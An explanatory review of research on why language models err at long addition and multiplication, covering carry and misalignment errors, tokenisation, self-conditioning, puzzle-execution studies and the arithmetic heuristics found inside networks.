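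Most of the errors fell into two classes. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of the sum for some shift of up to ten places in either direction. An arbitrary wrong answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time.

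In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, for example, the units add up to 9, so an answer that starts with 3 shows a close carry error. The researchers looked at the first wrong digit from the left and counted a close carry error if it was 1 too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was 1 too low and that column added up to 10.

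| Model | Errors explained by misalignment or close carries | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly erred by misaligning the numbers. Of the roughly 18,000 errors that fitted at least one of these classes, only 543 fitted both. Some models also produced answers that were at least 50% too long, occasionally by thousands of digits, which were counted separately.

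These classes are narrow, yet they cover many of the errors. Bie and colleagues found that close carries were far more common than any other combination of wrong digit and column total. If the errors were random slips, the wrong digit would often be off by more than 1, and errors would be as common in columns that add up to 4 or 15 as in those that add up to 9 or 10.

### Misalignment and tokens

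Some of the misalignment errors seem to depend on how the tokeniser splits numbers. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining one or two in a final, shorter token. It splits 347862 into 347 and 862, but 3478629 into 347, 862 and 9. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end.

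They then looked for the same pattern in other models. Misalignment errors rose and fell with a period of three digits in GPT-4o, which also uses three-digit tokens, and in Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to. The pattern didn't appear in the Gemini models or Gemma, which seem to use one token per digit. The misalignment was usually three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place in the Google models, so in each case the number seems to have moved by one whole token.

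Misalignment is at least partly systematic, because a random slip in an addition procedure wouldn't depend on whether the numbers have 30 digits or 31. But three-digit tokens can't be the root cause, since the models with one token per digit tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, except when a number mixes tokens of different lengths.

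Adding partial products could be harder than adding two numbers of equal length, because their tokens may not line up. In the addition test, the tokens of the two numbers always covered the same digit positions. In 347 × 86, a tokeniser like GPT-5's would split the partial product 2082 into 208 and 2, and 27760 into 277 and 60. The tens digit is then the last digit of a token in one number and the first digit of a token in the other. Writing the numbers with commas could help, because commas group digits from the right. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which such separators made GPT-4 more accurate at arithmetic.

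### Do carry errors strike at random?

Close carry errors look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues applied the idea of a constant, independent slip rate to close carries alone. If a model fails at each one with probability p, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is

p(1 − p)^i.

To test this, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries. About one column in five produces a close carry, so these problems typically had around 75 digits. They left out answers with other kinds of error and chose p for each model so that the formula matched its overall error rate. They then compared the position of the first error with the formula's prediction. With p = 0.05, for example, the prediction for 100 problems is 46 correct answers, about 5 failures at the first close carry and about 2.4 at the last.

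The predictions were often close. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B, whose carry errors showed no sign of depending on one another. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the rightmost close carry, which Bie and colleagues relate to the models' generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. The test is not very informative for GPT-5, which made only a handful of close carry errors on these problems.

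Even with a good fit, the same errors could recur on a second attempt, because testing on randomly chosen numbers can by itself make a fixed flaw look random. Suppose a model always fails to carry when a column adds up to 10 and the next two digits are 3 and 7. Such cases would be scattered through the problems and would produce much the same distribution. Giving the model the same problem many times would show whether it keeps failing at the same carry.

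*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an explanation in which carry errors are partly random and partly systematic. It relies on a quantity called carry potential, which measures how strongly the columns to the right push a carry into the next one:

carry potential = (total of the next column) ÷ 10 + (total of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

When adding 2,082 and 27,760, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 2, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.02 = 1.42. The carry is the whole-number part, 1. According to this theory, the network works with a slightly noisy version of the carry potential, so it gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the value past a whole number. The paper found that off-by-one errors did become much more common when the carry potential was close to a whole number.

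This accounts for close carry errors. When a column adds up to 9, including any carry into it, the carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1. When it adds up to 10, the potential lies between 1 and 1.1. A little noise can change the carry in either case. The dropped carry that turns 29,842 into 29,742 would be much less likely, since the potential there is 1.42, which is far from a whole number. Even if the noise is random, we can predict that it will cause errors mainly where the potential is close to a whole number.

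### Do the same errors occur in multiplication?

We can't simply apply the results of *AI-rithmetic* to the traces of reasoning-trained models. Bie and colleagues asked only for the answer and don't report the models' reasoning settings, so GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro may have worked through some of the sums in a hidden trace. Their account of carry errors assumes that the model produces the digits from left to right, which would be wrong if it had first worked out the sum from right to left. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

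There is some evidence that close carry errors also occur in written multiplication. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. When they read through the models' working, they found carry errors in columns that added up to 9 or 10, as well as single wrong digits. They don't say how common each type was.

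When small models multiply without any working, however, carry potential doesn't predict the errors. Bolton and colleagues fitted the noise theory to Qwen3.5-2B's answers to 2×2 problems, and it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. They think this is because multiplication combines many products and carries. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but the tens column of 99 × 99 produces a carry of 17.

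They found a different pattern instead. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was even if the right one was even, and odd if it was odd, in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model tended to write 0, 2, 6 or 8. Random digits would match in this way only 44.4% of the time. In the two highest columns the errors were mostly off by one instead, and the answers as a whole were usually close, with an average error of 1.1%. (*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) also found mostly off-by-one errors, but in the middle digits, when a small network gave 4×4 products directly.)

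These errors are clearly systematic, but not universal across models. The effect was much weaker in two other small Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which may have been too inaccurate to show it. A reasoning-trained model could make similar errors whenever it writes a product such as 1,234,567 × 9 without working it out digit by digit. But if it breaks the problem into small enough steps, Li and colleagues' results suggest that these products will rarely be the main source of error.

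Misplaced digits turn up in quite different tests. Li and colleagues found them in written multiplications, Bie and colleagues found them in additions, and R1's 21-digit answer is an example from a reasoning trace. Misalignment that occurs at some lengths but not others is another possible explanation for the erratic addition results that Raju and Netrapalli got from Gemini 2.5 Pro, since most of that model's errors in *AI-rithmetic* were misalignments.

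The two main kinds of error would affect the accuracy curve differently. If a model adds the partial products one at a time, a 10×10 problem has nine additions with about ten overlapping columns each. About a fifth of those columns have close carries, which makes about 18 close carries, compared with about 76 in a 20×20 problem. A model that fails at 1% of close carries and makes no other errors would get about 83% of the 10×10 problems and 47% of the 20×20 problems right. This drop is close to what the k² rule predicts, so carry errors can be concentrated in a fifth of the columns without making the curve steeper.

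The number of shifts doubles, from about 10 to about 20. If each had a 1% chance of going wrong, accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%, less than the k² rule predicts. Misplaced digits can therefore explain a steep fall like R1's only if each shift becomes more likely to go wrong as the numbers get longer. Li and colleagues found that these errors grow with length, which is some evidence for this, but their longest problems were much shorter than R1's.

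No published study appears to have counted the types of error in the multiplication traces of 2026's reasoning-trained models. The nearest count comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which examined 697 traces where models with reasoning switched on had failed at a simpler task, counting. In 434 of them (62%), the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some traces broke off early, some contradicted the answer, some described counting without doing any, and some only confirmed a number the model had written before it began to count. If multiplication traces are similar, researchers won't be able to trace most wrong products to a particular shift or carry.

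## Do models lack the procedure, or fail to carry it out for long?

To test whether a model lacks a general procedure or makes mistakes while following one, researchers can write the procedure into the prompt. If the model then gets long problems right, it either lacked the procedure before or wasn't using it. If accuracy still falls at about the same length, the model probably has trouble carrying out so many steps.

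Current models know the school method of multiplication only in the sense that they can state it correctly. They can still go wrong when the prompt sets out the method and the numbers are short. Hong and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the layout for long multiplication, with a worked example, and asked for 62 × 79. The model correctly wrote 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

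A model may also not follow the procedure in the prompt. A wrong answer then doesn't show that it can't carry out the steps, so researchers have to check its written work as well as its final answer.

### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the model only has to execute it. The prompt supplies the knowledge as a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. The researchers supply the plan by naming one or more words at each turn, and the model adds their values to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total becomes −39.

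Suppose a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

H = ln s ÷ ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 steps if p is 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning off and one word per turn. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

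The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when the researchers asked only for a word's value or only for the sum of two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse again when they also had to look up the numbers. This resembles the written multiplications that Li and colleagues examined, where models usually lost track of a digit or a shift and seldom got a digit product wrong.

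### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the text gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, regardless of whether the previous total was right.

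Both causes mattered. The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and planting more errors lowered their accuracy further. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

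The effect disappeared when the researchers switched reasoning on. Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

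The second reason limits how far the result applies to multiplication. A model usually multiplies two long numbers in a single trace, and nothing deletes the earlier lines, so a wrong partial product stays in its context until the end. The experiment shows that reasoning protects a model from wrong answers in earlier turns, but it doesn't test whether wrong lines in the current trace affect the model.

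Reasoning may not remove the problem entirely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the new solutions tended to contain errors similar in structure to the old ones. Telling the models that the earlier attempts were wrong did not fully solve the problem.

However, planted errors are an imperfect substitute for a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports that models trained to fix planted errors learned to fix those but not their own. A model might likewise respond differently to a total that a researcher altered than to one it miscalculated.

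### How a rising slip rate bends the curve

The k² rule assumes a constant slip rate. Suppose instead that the rate starts near zero and grows in proportion to the number of operations already done. The expected number of slips is then proportional to the square of the number of operations. Since the operations themselves grow with n², the expected slips grow with n⁴:

accuracy at kn digits ≈ (accuracy at n digits)^(k⁴).

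| Operand length | Constant slip rate | Steadily rising slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 95% | 95% |
| Twice as long | 81% | 44% |
| Three times as long | 63% | 2% |

A model could therefore follow one procedure throughout and still seem to collapse. But even this curve falls too slowly to match DeepSeek-R1, which almost always failed above 12×12. Going from 6×6 to 13×13 multiplies n⁴ by about 22, so an accuracy of 5% at 13×13 would imply about 87% at 6×6, but Marjanović and colleagues found no failures in 240 traces at that size. Either R1's slip rate rises faster than the curve assumes, or something else, such as the token limit or a change of method, contributes to the fall.

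Self-conditioning can't fully explain a steeper curve, because it begins only after a mistake and so affects the score only if the model repairs that mistake. The wrong line then stays in the trace and could make another slip more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls with length alone, even when the history is correct, and this can also make the first slip more likely.

### How many steps can a reasoning model carry out?

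Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the most words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, with no written reasoning, failed at four. R1 managed more than 100. The table shows four commercial models from 2025, all with reasoning on. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published step counts. They assume a constant error rate and 2n² operations for multiplying two n-digit numbers.

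| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step | Multiplication with as many operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 33×33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 15×15 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 14×14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 8×8 |

We shouldn't read the last column as a prediction, because looking up a word and adding its value is a different operation from multiplying two digits, and a running total is easier to track than a page of shifted partial products. The numbers can also be added in any order, so a network could in theory add many of them in a single pass. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel, and got similar results. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices.

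Still, the figures show that at least one reasoning model from 2025 could carry out about 2,000 simple steps in a row with few failures. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes about 450 operations. If a model like GPT-5 fails at that length, the number of steps alone is probably not the reason.

### Puzzles with the solution supplied

The best-known test of this kind uses puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four types of puzzle to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and gradually made the puzzles larger. Accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on every type. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

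Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution method to the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the standard recursive one: move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the others on top of it. Performance didn't improve, and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

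If the models already knew the method, which appears in many textbooks, supplying it wouldn't help them, so the result fits a failure of execution. The researchers therefore also tested a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces in a row must change places. Supplying a method didn't help there either, but that method was a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so this is a poor test of whether a model can execute a simple procedure.

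The position of the first wrong move is more informative. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, it typically came at around move 40 or 50. If a model makes its first error after about 50 moves on average, its error rate is about 2% per move. At that rate, it would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly. Its moves must have become less reliable on the larger puzzle well before its solution got long. The same model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with 10. An error rate that rises only with the length of the trace wouldn't produce either pattern.

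The models' reasoning also grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then shrank near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most models were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As in Dalton's multiplication tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of the failures may therefore come from abandoning the procedure.

Random token choices don't seem to cause the failures. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse at this setting. It failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with random choices. When R1 went wrong at temperature zero, it had given the wrong token the highest probability.

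### Were the puzzles a fair test?

Alex Lawsen quickly published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credits to the language model Claude Opus. He made three main objections, one of which was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original paper counted every answer to these versions as a failure.

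He also argued that long solutions use too many tokens. The first version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every step. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for 12 disks but not 13, and he acknowledges that the collapse came well before this. He now argues instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication that he cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

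For his third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A correct program states the whole procedure, so this is good evidence that the models knew it, but it doesn't show that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves. This is compatible with the finding by Shojaee's group that giving models the procedure didn't help them execute it. Lawsen and Shojaee's group disagree mainly about whether failing to execute a known procedure counts as a failure of reasoning.

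In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They answered the objection about tokens by pointing to illegal moves near the start of solutions, which a shortage of space at the end can't cause. They also noted that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

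Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't explain the whole collapse. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

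In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one Tower of Hanoi move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse in performance as the puzzles grew. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely from six. Five disks take 31 moves and six take 63, so if the error rate per move were constant, a model that solves 90% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 81% of six-disk puzzles.

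One explanation is that models lose their place in the method. *LEAD* (2026) sorted the errors of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 into wrong moves and wrong updates of the position. Most errors in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, while most in Checker Jumping were wrong updates, often in long rows of pieces of the same colour. Picking the wrong disk is similar to picking the wrong digit of an operand, because in both cases the model may know the rule but not which step comes next. This makes knowing a procedure harder to separate from executing it, since a model can only use a procedure if it can tell how far it has got.

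A system can keep track of this for the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that splits the Tower of Hanoi into small components. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Language models can therefore perform the individual steps reliably when a system organises the work, but a model multiplying in a single trace has to organise the work itself.

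### The same test with arithmetic

The closest large experiment to a supplied multiplication procedure is by Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 open models, most of them trained to reason, two numbers and a list of operations to perform. With inputs of 6 and 2, for example, a short procedure might be:

- add the two inputs (8)
- subtract the second input from that (6)
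- divide the result by the second input (3)
- multiply this by the first result (24)
- subtract the second result (18)

Each prompt contained every step of a procedure that was 5 to 95 steps long. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

We can't tell from the average accuracy whether models slipped at a constant rate per step. If they had, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would have become about 0.02% at 95, far below the 20% that the researchers found. But the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and very hard procedures. Repeated multiplication produced values larger than 10¹⁹⁰, while repeated addition kept them manageable, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Average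 accuracy across such a mixture can fall slowly because models still solve the easy cases.

The models that failed often did not finish the procedure. As procedures grew longer, models more often wrote fewer steps than the prompt required. From 5 to 95 steps, the share of answers with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 points for a small Qwen3 reasoning model and by 57 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. These figures are approximate because a program counted the steps by looking for numbered steps in the text. The share of responses with a final answer in the required form also fell, by about 25 points on average, so missing answers could account for more than half of the 43-point drop in accuracy.

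*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* describes a similar problem with multiplication itself. The researchers trained a model on the separate parts of the method, such as extracting digits and combining results, and then on the whole calculation. It still struggled to write a complete solution with every intermediate step, so they had to prompt it repeatedly to continue from where it had stopped.

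Raju and Netrapalli come closest to testing reasoning models on long multiplication with the procedure supplied. Their prompt spelled out the column method, and accuracy still fell steeply. They found the same type of decline when they asked the models to reverse a list, a task that has almost no procedure to learn and that the models very likely know how to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1, but all three became less accurate as the lists got longer.

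But giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a procedure made its addition errors less erratic, so a model may also know a suitable procedure and not use it consistently unless the procedure is supplied.

### One attempt at 13 digits

A forum user described something similar in multiplication. They asked o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and then apply it to two 13-digit numbers. The model explained the algorithm but didn't carry it out in full. It wrote that all the shifts and multiplications would take a long time, and its answer was wrong. The user told it to follow the algorithm even if that was slow, and the second answer was right.

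If this is typical, o3-mini had a working procedure for 13-digit numbers and failed because it took a shortcut. But this is an anecdote about one multiplication, and the second attempt could have been lucky. Another user reported that R1 also looks for shortcuts to avoid long calculations, and suggested that this comes from training on mathematics puzzles, where brute force is usually the wrong approach. That explanation is plausible but untested, though it fits R1's trace for 420,107,355 × 931,062,128, in which R1 rejected adding digit by digit as too time-consuming.

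Researchers could easily test this by giving the same model 100 random pairs of 13-digit numbers twice, once with an ordinary request and once with an instruction to write every partial product, and checking that it followed the instruction. If the instruction raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, most failures under the ordinary request would come from not using the procedure. If accuracy stayed at 10% while the model wrote out every step, the failures would come from mistakes in carrying out the procedure. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of this kind for long multiplication.

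### People slip too

People who know long multiplication also get long problems wrong. Multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes about 338 elementary operations, so someone who makes one mistake in every 200 operations would get the whole product right only about 18% of the time. Those errors wouldn't show that the person had never learned the method, and neither would switching methods between problems. Balter and colleagues cite research showing that people do switch, depending on the numbers, their experience and the context.

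The comparison shows that even frequent wrong answers are compatible with knowing a general procedure, but it doesn't show that models know one. We can tell that a person has learned the method by watching them work, asking why they moved a row to the left, and seeing them handle a longer problem when they have more time and paper. For a model, we need similar evidence from its traces and from experiments like the ones above.

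People can also make fewer mistakes by carrying out the same method more carefully. They can use squared paper to keep the columns straight, write down every carry, and check each row before going on. If the person who slips once in 200 operations catches and corrects eight out of nine slips, their chance of getting the 13×13 product right rises from 18% to about 83%. Casting out nines would catch roughly that share of errors if the wrong numbers were arbitrary.

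Better layout may help models too. It seemed to help when Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place. *LEAD* hypothesizes that numbering the pieces in Checker Jumping would help for much the same reason.

Checking has worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn before adding the next value. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space, and their accuracy collapsed earlier than it did without checking. Qwen3 models with reasoning on barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. The researchers contrast models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they didn't test people. Someone who multiplies by hand for hours may also tire and make more mistakes. A clearer difference is that a person can choose a check much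 shorter than the original calculation, whereas these models had to recalculate the entire sum and could go wrong again.

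## What does the network compute within a single step?

A reader can see in the trace where a model skipped a line or lost its place. But researchers have to look inside the network to learn whether it computes a single step, such as 7 × 6 = 42, with an exact procedure, a memorised table or a set of heuristics.

### The bag of heuristics

The idea that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" comes from Nikankin and colleagues. They studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had reasoning training. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both operands between 0 and 300. Each answer had to be a single token, which for Llama 3 means a number up to about 1,000. That allows 12 × 13 but not 47 × 86. The models wrote no intermediate steps, so each answer came from one forward pass.

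To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal values. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with the saved version. If this shifted probability from 158 towards 38, they counted the component as important. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then produced the answer. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads, while addition, subtraction and division needed six each.

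Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in those feed-forward layers. When a neuron is active, it raises the scores of some possible answers and lowers the scores of others. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the model's arithmetic. For each one, they recorded how active it was for every pair of operands and compared the pattern with a list of simple rules. They assigned a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron fitted that rule. They were able to assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in this way.

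One multiplication neuron, for example, is active when the numbers are multiples of 13, and it raises the scores of 585, 936, 546 and other multiples of 13. Another is active for even products between 150 and 180. Neither can solve a problem alone, but if both worked perfectly on 12 × 13, they would leave only 156, because the only other multiple of 13 between 150 and 180 is 169, which is odd.

Real neurons are less precise. The one for even products also raises the totals for 169, 171 and, for no obvious reason, 785. The network adds up the contributions of all its neurons, and the number with the highest total usually becomes the answer, so many imprecise contributions can together still give the right product.

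The researchers switched neurons off to test whether these patterns were a by-product of some other mechanism. Switching off every neuron that followed a particular rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. The researchers also used the rules to predict which neurons a given problem would need. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that followed unrelated rules. This is good evidence that the heuristics produce the answers.

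It is less clear why the heuristics sometimes fail. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to be the cause. Together, though, those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether another mechanism took over during training, as it should if consolidation had occurred. They examined copies of Pythia saved at different stages and found that the model relied mostly on heuristics from the earliest copy with reasonable arithmetic to the last. But the finished Pythia got only 27% of the multiplication problems right, compared with 84% for Llama 3 8B and 99% for Llama 3 70B, so it is a poor model in which to look for a finished procedure.

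The study also covered only models whose tokens can hold several digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently.

### Heuristic steps in a general algorithm

A model can follow a general algorithm in its trace even if it computes each step with heuristics. The basic step of column multiplication is to multiply two digits and add a carry between 0 and 8. This gives only 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 possible cases, so a network doesn't need a general rule to handle them. If its heuristics get all of them right, and the model also aligns and adds the partial products correctly, the written method works for operands of any length.

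Suppose instead that the heuristics always fail on one of the 900 cases. If all the cases came up equally often, a 10×10 problem, with 100 digit products, would avoid the faulty case about 89% of the time, and a 20×20 problem, with 400, about 64% of the time. This drop matches the k² rule, because 0.89 to the fourth power is about 0.64. A fixed flaw in the heuristics can therefore produce the same accuracy curve as random slips.

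Giving the model the same problem many times would distinguish the two, as it would for carry errors. DeepSeek-V3 made the same error twice when multiplying 1,234,567 by 8, which looks more like a flaw, although it could have copied the second error from the first.

The size of the steps also matters. o3-mini multiplied 1,234,567 by 9 in one line, without written working. There are tens of millions of possible lines like this, so heuristics are much less likely to cover them all than to cover 900 digit-by-digit products.

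### Why the middle digits are hardest

Heuristics tend to fail on the middle digits when a model has to write a long product directly. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications, with operands of three to five digits, and measured accuracy separately for each digit of the answer. (The first author is Chunyuan Deng, not the Yuntian Deng who tested o1.) The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but in the middle of the longer products accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as picking a digit at random.

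The columns of 347 × 86 show why:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 24 + 56 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 18 + 32 | 8 | 58 | 8 |
| Thousands | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last digit depends on one product, 7 × 6. The first digits depend mainly on the size of the answer, which a model can estimate by rounding. Neither shortcut gives the hundreds digit, because an estimate within 1% could be off by about 300, and the exact digit depends on five of the six digit products, directly or through carries. In a 5×5 problem, the middle column has five products to add, plus a carry that depends on ten others.

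Deng and colleagues measured this by keeping only some digits of the operands, setting the rest to zero, multiplying what was left and checking how often a given digit of the product was still right. One digit from each operand is always enough to get the last digit of the product, but the middle digits need many more. The models did well at the same positions where a few digits are enough, and the researchers concluded that models learn a series of increasingly complicated shortcuts rather than multiplication.

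The match is good evidence that some digits are easier to learn than others, but weaker evidence that the models never learn a procedure. A network that had partly learned a correct procedure would probably also get the easy digits right first. The researchers measured outputs and didn't examine the networks' internal computations.

In another experiment they trained the models to give two, four or eight times the product. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points, which they take as a sign that models learn mappings between symbols. But a model that calculated the product could presumably learn to double it easily, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

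The first and last digits aren't always easy, either. Rounding 347 × 86 to 350 × 86 gives 30,100, which starts with the wrong digit because the exact product is 29,842. A small change in the operands can also change the first digit from 9 to 1, since 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) make the same point with 20-digit numbers in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, and argue that models which predict the first digit well probably do so by rounding.

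Their results also show that the last digit is not always easy. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with two solved examples in the prompt but no extra training on multiplication. The table shows the average probability the models gave to the correct digit on ten 5×5 problems.

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the rest of the product supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
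| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The models that Deng and colleagues studied had trained on thousands of products, which may be why they learned the rule for the last digit.

The last column of the table is odd because the last digit of a product doesn't depend on the digits before it. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model continues differently after correct digits than after its own wrong ones, which resembles self-conditioning. Misjudging the length of the answer may also contribute. On 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama models most often ended the number instead of writing the sixth digit.

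### A network that holds a multiplication procedure

Networks can learn more than heuristics, at least for numbers of a single length. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained very small networks, with two layers of four attention heads each, to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Both the operands and the answer were written units digit first, the order in which carries move.

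After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, the network got only about 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. The units, tens and leading digits improved almost at once and the hundreds digit improved later, but the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit never became reliable.

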